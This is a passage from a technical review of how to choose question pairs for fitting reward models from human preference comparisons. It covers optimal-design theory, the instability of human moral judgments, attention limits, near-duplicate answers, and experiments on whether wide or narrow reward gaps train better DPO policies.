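Scheid and colleagues stress that the most useful questions don't have to involve the best answers. If two excellent answers have nearly the same embedding, a choice between them provides little information, and comparing one of them with a worse but different answer provides more. Asking people to judge bad answers does no harm, since only the final reward model matters.

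They judge the fitted model by its simple regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best available answer and the answer the model scores highest, on the prompt where that gap is largest. With k embedding coordinates and T comparisons, the expected regret is at most of order k/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate than k/√T for every possible set of answers and weights. Halving the guaranteed regret therefore takes about four times as many comparisons, and so does keeping the same guarantee with twice as many coordinates.

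The theorem's rate is more useful than its specific numbers. The theorem requires the number of comparisons, T, to be at least k², which is 16.8 million for an embedding with 4,096 coordinates. Under the paper's assumptions, regret can never exceed 2, and the guaranteed bound falls below 2 only after roughly 70 billion comparisons. The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 18,000 (own calculations). The result shows that the design makes the best use of extra comparisons in the worst case, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether 10,000 comparisons are enough.

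The guarantee also depends on seeing the whole pool first. Suppose instead that prompts arrive one at a time and the developer must choose a pair of answers to each immediately. Scheid and colleagues prove that for some sequences of prompts, the regret of every method, including the greedy one, then stays above a fixed level no matter how many people answer.

Mukherjee and colleagues extend a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to questions in which a person ranks K answers, with pairs as the case K = 2. For pairs, let V now be the average of d dᵀ under the design. By this theorem, the design with the largest det V also minimises the largest value of dᵀV⁻¹d over the pool, and that minimum equals k, the number of attributes. The D-optimal design therefore also gives the best protection against a badly predicted reward gap, at least as V measures it. A developer can check a design by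 computing the largest value of dᵀV⁻¹d. If it is well above k, the design can be improved. The theorem also guarantees that some optimal design uses at most k(k + 1)/2 distinct questions, or three for two attributes, however large the pool is.

The advantage over random selection is greatest when some attribute rarely varies. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a pool in which only one question is informative about one of three features. If the pool held 400 questions, random selection would ask that question once in 400 times on average, whereas the optimal design would ask it half the time (own calculation).

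For pairs, they guarantee that the largest squared error of a predicted reward gap is at most of order k²/n after n comparisons. Taking the square root gives the same rate as Scheid's. They also bound the chance of putting two answers in the wrong order. This bound falls exponentially with n times the squared reward gap, so answers half as far apart in reward need about four times as many comparisons. It contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a sample size either.

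The test of the method used embeddings of real questions and answers, reduced to between 36 and 100 features, with human feedback simulated from a fitted model. On questions from Anthropic's preference data, the method needed 300 comparisons to match what the next-best methods achieved with 1,000. The simulated people follow the assumed choice model exactly, which favours any method derived from that model. Reducing the embeddings makes the calculation feasible, but the method can then only find trade-offs that survive the reduction.

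Both papers require the embeddings and the weights to have a length of at most 1. This limit makes it safe to ignore p(1 − p) in their theorems, because no reward gap can then exceed 2 and no pair can be more lopsided than 88 to 12. The running example breaks the assumption, because its weights have a length of 6.3 once the embeddings are rescaled to fit. Any pool in which 98% of people prefer one of two answers also breaks it, since that implies a gap of 3.9. Allowing longer weights would keep the guarantees but make their constants much worse, and the design would still use comparisons on pairs whose outcomes everyone can predict.

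## The case that human answers limit robustness more than pair choice

Every design so far assumes that people have one set of weights and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The fourth school of thought doubts this. If people change their minds from one day to the next, or care about brevity in some comparisons and ignore it in others, there may be no single set of weights to recover, however well the pairs are chosen.

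### Asking the same person again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Four features described each patient in the first study and five in the second, including the years of life the patient would gain and the number of dependents. People judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers designed three of these to have an obvious answer and three to divide opinion. They shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make repeats harder to recognise. They analysed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

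In the second study, about 99% of answers to the obvious pairs matched the person's own usual choice, compared with 86–88% for the divisive pairs. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

The number of features that differed did not explain the reversals, since one of the obvious pairs differed on all five features and still got 99% consistent answers. How close the two patients were in priority explained them better. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each person's answers and used them to calculate the difference in priority, which is the reward gap. On the divisive pairs, people with smaller gaps reversed themselves more often (the rank correlation between gap and consistency was 0.54). Some of this correlation may be circular, because the weights seem to have come from all of a person's answers, including repeats, and reversing on a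 pair pulls its fitted gap towards zero.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoids that problem by fitting each person's weights to the non-repeated pairs only. It still found more reversals where the gap was small. The analysis covered 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, about a third of those who passed the attention checks. On average, they went against their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair.

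The Bradley-Terry model predicts some reversals, so reversals alone don't refute it. If the reward gap between two options stayed at 1.8, a person would still pick the lower-reward option 14% of the time, and the model predicts more reversals at smaller gaps. Fitting each session separately gives better evidence against fixed weights. In the second study of Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of all possible pairs. The figure was 73.4% for models of two different people and 88.6% for models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule. The researchers conclude that people change how they decide between sessions. However, the simulated person never made an error, so ordinary noise could account for part of the difference between 79.6% and 88.6%.

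Keswani and colleagues found signs of both noise and real change. Some participants considered fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. A developer would want to average out the effects of fatigue or a bad mood. But if someone changed their mind after thinking about the question, it is unclear whether the reward model should be fitted to their earlier or later answers.

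### What unstable answers do to close calls

Boerstler and colleagues warn that people are most likely to reverse the answers that best locate their point of indifference. The information matrix already accounts for this tendency, and purely random errors do less harm on close comparisons than on others.

Suppose people click at random on 10% of all comparisons in the running example. The share who choose the accurate answer in (1, −1) then falls from 88% to 84%, while the close call (0.5, −1) stays at 50%. The fitted weights shrink to 3.4 and 1.7, but the trade-off rate is still 2 (own calculations).

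Errors that lean in one direction are worse. If a bias toward length adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the longer answer in both pairs, the fit converges to weights of 4 and 1.6 and a trade-off rate of 2.5. Errors that last a whole session also cause trouble, because answers within the session are not independent. Suppose a person's trade-off rate shifts from session to session with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the scale of the weights is known. After 200 close calls in one session, the standard error of the person's estimated long-run rate is 0.52, almost entirely because of the shift. Spreading the same 200 questions over ten sessions reduces the standard error to 0.21 (own calculations).

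A group may also split almost evenly on a pair that none of its members finds close. On one of the kidney pairs, 52.9% of all answers favoured the first patient, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 in a pooled Bradley-Terry model. Yet individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so many of them had fairly firm but opposing views. A rule that selects evenly split pairs would keep choosing this one, although more answers would mostly measure how many people in the sample favoured each patient.

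Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated several of these problems and compared two adaptive rules with random pairs. One rule picks the pair closest to the current decision boundary, and the other is Bayesian. When errors depended only on the reward gap, the Bayesian rule needed fewer questions than random selection. When the simulated person's preferences changed drastically and there were many features, both adaptive rules matched random pairs or did worse, because their questions were based on outdated answers. The advantage also disappeared when the fitted model differed greatly from how the person decided.

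### Weights that depend on the pairs shown

Fitted weights make the sum of (y − p)d zero. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the true weights make every pair's contribution zero on average, so they solve the equation whichever pairs people see. If the model is wrong, such weights may not exist. The fit then has to balance errors on some pairs against errors on others, and showing one kind of pair more often changes that balance.

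Suppose a person uses weights of 4 for accuracy and 2 for brevity when two answers differ by less than 0.5 in accuracy, but ignores brevity when they differ by more. This is sensible, since a large difference in accuracy may be enough to decide between them. Take two narrowly contrasting pairs, (0.4, −1) and (0.4, 0), and two widely contrasting ones, (0.6, −1) and (0.6, 0). The next table shows the weights to which the fit converges as the number of answers grows without limit (own calculations).

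| Share of narrow pairs | Accuracy weight | Brevity weight | Trade-off rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 4.52 | 1.90 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4.71 | 1.66 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 4.57 | 1.15 | 4.0 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 0.00 | none (brevity has no value) |

The same person, answering by the same rule, appears to value brevity a lot, a little or not at all, depending on the survey. In the mixed surveys the accuracy weight is also too high, although the person always uses a weight of 4. Standard errors and bootstrap intervals don't reveal these errors, because they measure how much the result would vary if the developer repeated the same survey. With enough answers, both would be very small in every row.

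Calculated designs are especially vulnerable to this mistake because they use fewer comparisons by leaving out the pairs that would reveal it. The D-optimal survey from the previous section uses the pairs (0.89, −1) and (0.11, −1), and with this person it converges to weights of 6.56 and 2.28, a trade-off rate of 2.9. The A-optimal survey uses (1, −1) and (0, −1) and converges to 6 and 2, a rate of 3. Each survey fits two weights to two kinds of pair, so the fit reproduces every share exactly and the developer has no way to notice the mistake.

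### Close in value, or hard to tell apart

A person may also split evenly on a pair because they cannot see the difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a choice as

η + βΔ

where Δ is the reward gap the person would see after careful thought, β measures how much attention the pair gets, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with η = 0 and β = 1 for every pair. If β is the same everywhere but differs from 1, only the scale changes. The trouble starts when β varies from pair to pair.

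With no default, an even split can mean that either Δ or β is zero. The two answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that nobody checked for. Repeating the question does not separate these cases, because the choices depend only on the product βΔ. Information about Δ also falls with the square of β. Xing's lower bound implies that determining which option is better with 95% reliability takes at least four answers for a gap of 1 and full attention, and at least 325 with a tenth of the attention (own calculations from the bound). The bound also applies to adaptive methods. Uncertainty sampling can be counterproductive here because it favours even splits, including those produced by an unnoticed error.

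Uneven attention can put the wrong answer first even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In one version of the example, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, because the flaw in C is easy to spot next to B. If people see the three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit converges to rewards of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. A comes first if more than 42% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs (own calculations).

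Xing also proves that more answers, a richer model or a prior can't solve the problem in general, because for any set of rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. The result is this broad because each pair can have its own default. If a developer can justify assuming that attention and defaults follow a simple pattern, the choices become informative again.

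Xing tested whether a single score per language model could explain the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that Huang and colleagues had used to test rankings. If every model has a single score, the log-odds around any loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, must add up to zero. Among 32 models with enough votes, scores could not account for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where votes departed from the scores only by chance (p = 0.008). The misfit is real but small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and weaker when ties count as half a win (p = 0.06). Xing notes that pooling different voters and prompts could also cause it. A linear reward with a few attributes is less flexible than a separate score for each language model, so its misfit could be larger.

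### Different people and near-duplicate answers

Pooling answers from people who disagree can hide the average reward even when everyone pays full attention. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show this with two populations choosing between the same two options. In the first population, everyone has a reward gap of 0.69 in favour of the second option, so two-thirds of people choose it. In the second population, half the people overwhelmingly prefer the second option and the other half prefer the first by about 0.69, so two-thirds again choose the second. The average gap in the second population can be arbitrarily large, yet no method can distinguish the two populations using these choices.

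Since the pooled model is wrong, the fit again depends on what people compare, and near-duplicates can change the ranking. When each option has its own score and people compare all pairs equally often, the usual fit with a ridge penalty ranks the options by their average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three groups of people and three options, X, Y and Z. X wins 54.5% of its comparisons with the other two, Y wins 50.0% and Z wins 45.5%. If an exact copy of Z is added, Y's average rises to 54.6% because Y usually beats Z, and X's falls to 51.4% because X usually loses to Z (own calculations from their example). Y now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. If everyone shared one Bradley-Terry reward, adding a copy would make no difference to an unpenalised fit with plenty of answers.

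Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so Procaccia and colleagues propose giving near-duplicates less weight. They treat every possible option as a point in a space of attributes and assign each point to the nearest option in the data set. An option's weight is the share of the space assigned to it, and each comparison is weighted in proportion to the product of its two options' weights. In one example, options at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) on a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third option at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375. The researchers prove that with enough comparisons of every pair, adding a sufficiently close copy changes the weighted fit by an arbitrarily small amount.

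The researchers tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by a small language model, which also simulated three types of annotator who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the ordinary fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted fit, the rewards barely changed. The researchers say this demonstration does not show how common the problem is in practice.

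The remedy also makes the fit depend on how the developer measures distance between answers instead of how often a language model repeats itself, and both are arbitrary. For example, stretching the brevity scale would change the weights. The remedy makes the fit more stable, but not necessarily closer to anyone's true preferences.

### How designers can respond

Someone who favours calculated designs can accept most of this and add questions that test the choice model. In the worked example, answers to the survey with half narrow and half wide pairs are enough to reveal the error in the fit. The fit predicts that the more accurate answer wins 56% of the time in (0.4, −1) and 76% in (0.6, −1), but the true shares are 40% and 92%. With 40 answers to each of the four pairs, a standard goodness-of-fit test would detect the misfit about four times in five (own calculations). The developer could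 then fit a separate brevity weight for pairs that differ by more than 0.5 in accuracy and would recover weights of 2 and 0. But thinking of the right extra term is much harder with thousands of embedding coordinates than with two named attributes.

Repeated questions also help, especially in different sessions, because they separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency. But they leave less room for new questions; in the second kidney study, repeats took up 12 of the 60 questions in each session. They also can't show whether a person is inconsistent because the options are close or because an important difference is hard to see.

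Xing suggests recording response times. In an existing data set, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, and the times carried information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. People in the second kidney study were also slower when they went against their usual choice, taking 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. An even split with slow answers may therefore indicate a close call, while one with fast answers may indicate that people did not look carefully. Neither study tested this on answers from language models, where reading time would make response times harder to interpret.

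A more active approach is to tell people what to look at. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, did this for a robot arm that carries objects across a cluttered surface. A person first demonstrates the task, and an existing method sorts the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those the person neglected and those irrelevant to the task. The robot then builds a prior over the feature weights that preserves what it learned about the first group, is flat on the neglected features and keeps the irrelevant ones near zero. It chooses its questions by information gain, so they mostly concern the neglected features. Before the questions, it names those features and asks the person to focus on them. When it updates the weights, it assumes that the person ignored everything else.

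In simulations without the explanations, the new prior improved the reward of the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard adaptive selection. Merker and colleagues then tested the prior and the explanations, separately and together, on 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks in every condition. Both significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier with explanations and reported a lower workload, but they did not significantly prefer those conditions.

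This is good evidence that directing attention makes answers more useful, but the researchers had told participants which four objectives to pursue and shown them examples of good behaviour. The study measured how well the robot recovered an assigned reward, and people's own preferences might be less settled. The robot also always had correct information about which feature had been neglected, whereas in practice it could misidentify that feature.

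Narrow questions can make trade-off rates less accurate. When the simulated demonstrations neglected only one feature, the learned reward with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant in the user study was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature. In the running example, a developer could ask about brevity alone with the pair (0, −1) and about accuracy alone with (1, 0). If people paid full attention to brevity but only half as much to accuracy, because checking facts is tedious, the fit would converge to weights of 2 and 2 and a trade-off rate of 1 (own calculation). The developer would still need some pairs like (1, −1) that make people weigh both attributes at once.

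## Wide gaps or close calls, fixed lists or adaptive questions: the experiments

Strongly contrasting pairs and close calls have both done well in experiments, but few of these fit named weights like those for accuracy and brevity. Most experiments train a policy, meaning a language model or image generator, and measure the quality of its outputs. They usually train it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Of four studies from 2025 that compare gap sizes, three found that narrow gaps produce worse policies and one found that they produce better ones.

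### The worst response is a poor one to reject

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied both the preferred and the rejected response in each pair. They had two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B write 200 responses per prompt, which a reward model called ArmoRM scored. For each prompt, they kept seven responses: the best, the worst and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. Seven responses make 21 pairs, none of which a human judged. Training a separate policy on each kind of pair for each of the four models produced 84 policies. The researchers measured each policy's win rate, corrected for answer length, on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test.

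They repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 responses per prompt. Before this training, the model's win rate was 24%. Afterwards, the win rates (in %) were as follows:

| Rejected response | Chosen: the best | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | 28.42 | – |
| μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| The worst | 42.01 | 39.35 |

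Pairs with narrow gaps did badly, but so did every pair that contained the worst response, and the width of the gap cannot explain the second result. If the scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 400 responses each lie about 3σ from the mean. Pairing the best response with one at μ − 2σ gives a gap of about 5σ, as does pairing one at μ + 2σ with the worst. The first pairing reached 49% and the second only 39%, so the choice of rejected response mattered apart from the width of the gap.

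Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting, because best-versus-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They also argue mathematically that the expected gap between the best and worst of n responses grows like 2σ√(2 log n), and that the DPO loss flattens out at large gaps. But they put ArmoRM's scores into the loss, whereas DPO is given only which response won. The gap in its loss comes from the policy's own probabilities. A simpler possibility, which they did not test, is that the worst of several hundred responses is often garbled or cut off, so learning to avoid it would teach a policy little about ordinary quality.

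The exact figure of two standard deviations is less certain than the warning about the worst response. With 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points (own calculation), so the table does not clearly separate μ, μ − σ and μ − 2σ. The researchers' practical recipe is to reject the worst of five random responses and pick the best of all n. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it lies only 1.2σ below the mean on average (own calculation). With this recipe, all four models still improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for one model at the end.

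### Image pairs and prompts with several constraints

Image generators also learned poorly from narrow gaps. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt and scored them with the reward model ImageReward. They then trained with DPO on the pair with the widest score gap, the pair with the narrowest, or all six possible pairs. The widest pairs gave the fastest learning and the best final result, the narrowest gave the worst, and the full set came in between.

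They attribute this to DPO ignoring the size of the gap between scores. In their example, four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. DPO treats the win of 0.07 over 0.05 the same as the win of 0.9 over 0.1, although the smaller difference could easily be noise. Their alternative weights each image by its distance from the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. The best image gets a weight of 1.73 and the other three get −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64 (own calculation), so training hardly separates those three from each other. This method used all four images and did better than DPO trained on only the widest pairs, so near ties were not harmful once training took the size of the gap into account.

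Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, measured the gap between two responses by counting broken requirements. Each prompt contains several requirements, such as a word limit, and GPT-4o-mini checks whether each response meets them. If the preferred response breaks a requirement, the method reverses that requirement in the prompt, for example by turning a maximum length into a minimum. The preferred response then meets every requirement, and the gap is the number of requirements the other response breaks.

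The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of 5,000 pairs with different gaps. The table shows the results on SysBench, which tests instruction following over five turns of conversation. The last row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, which used 5,000 pairs with mixed gaps.

| Requirements on which the responses differ | Requirements met (%) | Instructions met in full (%) | Score for consecutive turns |
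|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 83.2 | 69.9 | 44.1 |
| Two | 82.9 | 70.3 | 44.2 |
| One | 80.9 | 67.7 | 41.7 |
| Mixed | 83.5 | 70.9 | 44.3 |

Only the pairs with a single difference did clearly worse. On a second test, Multi-IF, they scored 1.4 to 2.2 points below the pairs with three or more differences. Huang and colleagues suggest that wider gaps protect against mistakes by the automatic judge, though they did not measure its error rate in this experiment. If the judge had a 10% chance of being wrong about each difference, independently, it would be wrong about 10% of single-difference pairs but wrong about most of the differences in only 2.8% of three-difference pairs (own calculation).

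Reversing requirements also turns every pair into a dominance pair. A pair with one difference offers a small advantage and no disadvantage, unlike a close call such as (0.5, −1), where a person has to weigh one attribute against another. The experiment doesn't test whether close calls help to determine trade-off rates, but it does suggest that dominance pairs suit a policy that should simply meet every requirement. With 5,000 pairs each, training on reversed pairs scored 2.9 to 4.2 points higher on SysBench than ordinary DPO, though the new method also changes the loss.

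### Pairs in which a model contradicts the label

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion about narrow gaps. They started from comparisons that already had labels and kept a tenth of them. To measure the gap, they used a language model trained with DPO, π, and the same model before that training, π_ref. The difference between the two models defines an implicit reward for each response y to a prompt x:

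r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where β is a constant. The gap is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The researchers kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, trained reward models based on Gemma 2 and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of labelled comparisons. The table shows overall accuracy in percent. SDPO is an existing selection method that favours large margins and pairs about which a reward model is confident.

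| Data set | Source of labels | Smallest gaps (10%) | SDPO (10%) | Random (10%) | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | people | 70.6 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Anthropic | people | 70.5 | – | 68.0 | 71.1 |
| Skywork | synthetic | 75.9 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | synthetic | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | synthetic | 75.2 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

Choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps produced better reward models than random selection on all five data sets. It also produced better DPO policies on the four sets tested, by 0.9 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. But the study did not test simply choosing the pairs with the widest gaps. SDPO, the closest substitute, also produced better reward models than random selection on every set that included it.

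The gains were uneven across subjects. On Skywork, using the selected tenth instead of a random tenth raised accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons from 64% to 78%, but lowered it on reasoning from 63% to 61%. The full data reached 84% on reasoning. The selected pairs were also longer than average. Picking the longest tenth improved overall accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the tenth with the smallest gaps, so length explains only part of the gain.

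The gap is negative when the selecting model prefers the response that the label rejects. Qi and colleagues rank the most negative gaps first, so close calls, with gaps near zero, come later. If the selecting model contradicts more than 10% of the labels, those contradictions fill the selected tenth, which then includes close calls only if the cut-off happens to fall near zero. The researchers justify their rule by the strong training signal from gaps near zero. They describe negative gaps as undesirable because they suggest a reversed label, but their rule selects those pairs first.

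Their test of different selection sizes hints at the risk. On SHP, the 5% of pairs with the smallest gaps gave an accuracy of 62.8%, while the smallest 10% gave 70.6%. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and a random 7,700 pairs from Skywork gave 71.9%, although the two data sets differ in other ways. The pairs with the very smallest gaps probably include many wrong labels.

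### Which explanation fits the conflict

The four studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Meaning of the gap | Source of labels | What they trained | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | difference in ArmoRM scores | ArmoRM | language models, with DPO | win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | difference in ImageReward scores | ImageReward | image generators, with DPO | speed of learning and final quality |
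| Huang and colleagues | number of requirements that differ | GPT-4o-mini | a language model, with a variant of DPO | following of instructions |
| Qi and colleagues | signed difference in implicit reward | people or automatic scoring | reward models, and language models with DPO | accuracy on RewardBench, win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |

Most of the conflict arises because the studies define the gap differently. In the first three studies, the same scores or checks determine both the label and the gap, so the gap cannot be negative, and a small gap means that the two responses are similar in quality. For Qi and colleagues, a small gap often means that a model disagrees with the label, and the responses may differ a lot. A new model can learn from these pairs something that the selecting model got wrong, which it cannot learn from near ties.

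Wrong labels are a weaker explanation. If they were the main problem with small gaps, Qi's method should work worse on human labels, which tend to be noisy, than on synthetic ones. Its advantage over random selection was 1.7 and 2.5 points on the two human sets and between 1.3 and 4.0 on the synthetic ones, so there is no clear difference. Wrong labels also quickly become rare as the gap grows. If a scorer's errors have half the standard deviation of true quality, it ranks the worse response higher in 36% of pairs whose scores differ by 0.25σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This falls to 8% at a difference of 1σ and 0.2% at 2σ (own calculations, assuming normal distributions). Wrong labels could therefore help explain poor results from the narrowest pairs, but not from the widest pairs, which also did badly in Xiao's experiment.

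An automatic scorer can also cause trouble by being too consistent. With weights of 4 and 2, the pair (0.55, −1) has a reward gap of 0.2 in favor of the more accurate answer, so a person picks that answer 55% of the time. If a scorer always picks the answer with the higher reward, a Bradley-Terry fit to its labels would make the gap infinite. When people label the pair, their disagreement shows that it is close. Experiments with such scorers therefore probably understate how useful close calls are when people do the labeling.

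Qi's selection helped both reward models and DPO policies, so the training method doesn't explain why it worked. The training method may matter for wide gaps, though, since SDPO helped reward models but gave policies no advantage over random selection on any of the four data sets. The success of best-of-16 selection in the linear reward models of Pukdee and colleagues doesn't necessarily contradict Xiao's results either, because the experiments may have covered different parts of the same curve. The best and worst of 16 responses are only about 3.5σ apart on average if scores are normally distributed, compared with 5.9σ for 400 (own calculations). Xiao's policies also did slightly better with the best and worst of 20 responses than with those of five (46.9% against 45.2%), before falling to 43.0% with 60.

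### Choosing pairs once or after every batch

The dispute over fixed and adaptive lists has fewer direct tests. The largest comparison of selection rules is by Shen and colleagues, who ran it on three language models with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data. An existing reward model supplied all the answers. The researchers trained a small neural network on fixed embeddings and repeated each experiment five times. They compared these rules:

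| Rule | What it picks |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | the batch with the largest determinant of the information matrix |
| Past-aware D-optimal | the same, but counting earlier comparisons as well |
| Entropy (uncertainty sampling) | pairs with predicted probabilities closest to one half |
| Maximum difference | pairs with the largest predicted reward gap |
| Design matrix | the widest spread of attribute differences, ignoring predicted probabilities |
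| Coreset | a small set on which the fit resembles the fit to the whole pool |
| BatchBALD | the batch with the largest expected information gain |
| Random | pairs drawn by chance |

After each batch, they retrained the network and measured how well it ranked 500 responses to each new prompt and how good its top-ranked response was. The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures and varied least between runs. Maximum difference, which shows the strongest predicted contrasts, did worse. So did uncertainty sampling, although it improved most when the researchers allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. Those pairs have more varied attribute differences, which would help a rule that otherwise ignores attribute contrast.

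This is good evidence for combining attribute contrast with uncertain answers, but not for using a fixed list of questions, because all the D-optimal surveys used probabilities from the latest fit. Even the design-matrix rule, which ignores those probabilities, measured attributes in the network's last hidden layer, and those attributes changed with each retraining.

The researchers also varied the batch size from 125 to 1,000 comparisons. The D-optimal rules did better with small batches, which may be due to more frequent updates to the weights, a larger choice of pairs, or both. The choice was larger because each batch was selected from a new draw of 500 prompts and 20,000 candidate pairs. Collecting 1,000 answers therefore meant searching 160,000 candidates with batches of 125, but only 20,000 with a single batch of 1,000 (own calculations). The other rules showed no clear effect of batch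 size.

Adaptive rules also have to estimate how uncertain a large reward model is. Shen and colleagues estimate uncertainty only in the last layer, which is fast enough to choose pairs while a person waits. BatchBALD requires a Bayesian version of the model and was less stable in their tests. They suggest that the simpler method benefits from fitting the earlier layers directly rather than placing a prior on them. However, it leaves out uncertainty about those layers, which could be large when the network has seen only a few comparisons.

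### Asking only where the order is in doubt

Zhao and Jun argue that D-optimal design spends answers on the wrong pairs if the goal is to put every pair in the right order. A wide confidence interval for a reward gap does no harm if the whole interval lies above zero. Their greedy rule therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |predicted reward gap|

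This example uses the earlier survey, with 100 answers each to (1, −1) and (0.5, −1), and sets the half-width to two standard errors. The dominance pair (1, 1) has the widest interval but a predicted gap of 6, so its score is 2.4 − 6 = −3.6. The score is −1.4 for (1, −1) and 0.4 for the close call (0.5, −1), so the rule selects the close call next (own calculations). A rule based only on width would have selected the dominance pair.

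The reduction in the number of answers can be large. Zhao and Jun consider d pairs that each depend on a different attribute. One pair has a small reward gap ε, and the others have a gap of 1. Up to logarithmic factors, their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers, whereas a rule that reduces the widest interval needs d/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 200 and 10,000 (own calculation). The example favors adaptive selection because most pairs need few answers and the one that needs many isn't known in advance.

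The same property is a weakness when a pool contains near ties. The theory assumes that no reward gap is zero, but the gap for the close call (0.5, −1) is zero. People split evenly on it however often they are asked, so the rule could use all the remaining questions on that pair. Even with a gap of 0.01, it would take about 160,000 answers for a 95% interval to exclude zero (own calculation). Getting that order wrong would do almost no harm, so a developer should probably stop asking about a pair once its gap is known to be small.

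Zhao and Jun's other algorithm, which comes with a general guarantee, uses adaptive selection only to plan the survey. It selects questions in rounds, dropping pairs once their order seems clear. It then repeats all the selected questions and fits the final weights to the new answers alone, because the error bound holds only if the choice of questions did not depend on the answers used in the fit. The final fit therefore uses a fixed list, and repeating the questions doubles their number. The greedy rule avoids the repetition but lacks the same guarantee. Zhao and Jun report that their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and simulated preference data.

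### What carries over to small sets of human answers

None of these studies fitted named weights to a few dozen human answers. The human data in Qi's experiments are the most similar, but a tenth of SHP is still 38,500 comparisons. Applying the same selection to a small survey would be dangerous, because the sign of the gap depends on which answer the person preferred. Suppose 100 people judge each of the pairs (1, −1), (0.5, −1) and (1, 1), and the selecting model has the true weights of 4 and 2. The 30 smallest signed gaps would typically come from the 12 people who preferred the brief, inaccurate answer in (1, −1) and 18 people who judged the close call. If those 18 split evenly, both fitted weights go to minus infinity, as though people disliked accuracy and brevity (own calculation). The selection also saves no human effort, since it starts after everyone has answered. On Skywork it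 cut the computing time for the whole process from 126 minutes to 83.

Xiao's warning about extreme responses is easier to apply. If the worst of many responses is garbled, people will reject it whatever their trade-off rate, so their answers will reveal little about the weights. Huang's finding about single differences transfers less well, because dominance pairs of any size can't reveal a person's trade-off rate unless the scale of the gaps is also known.

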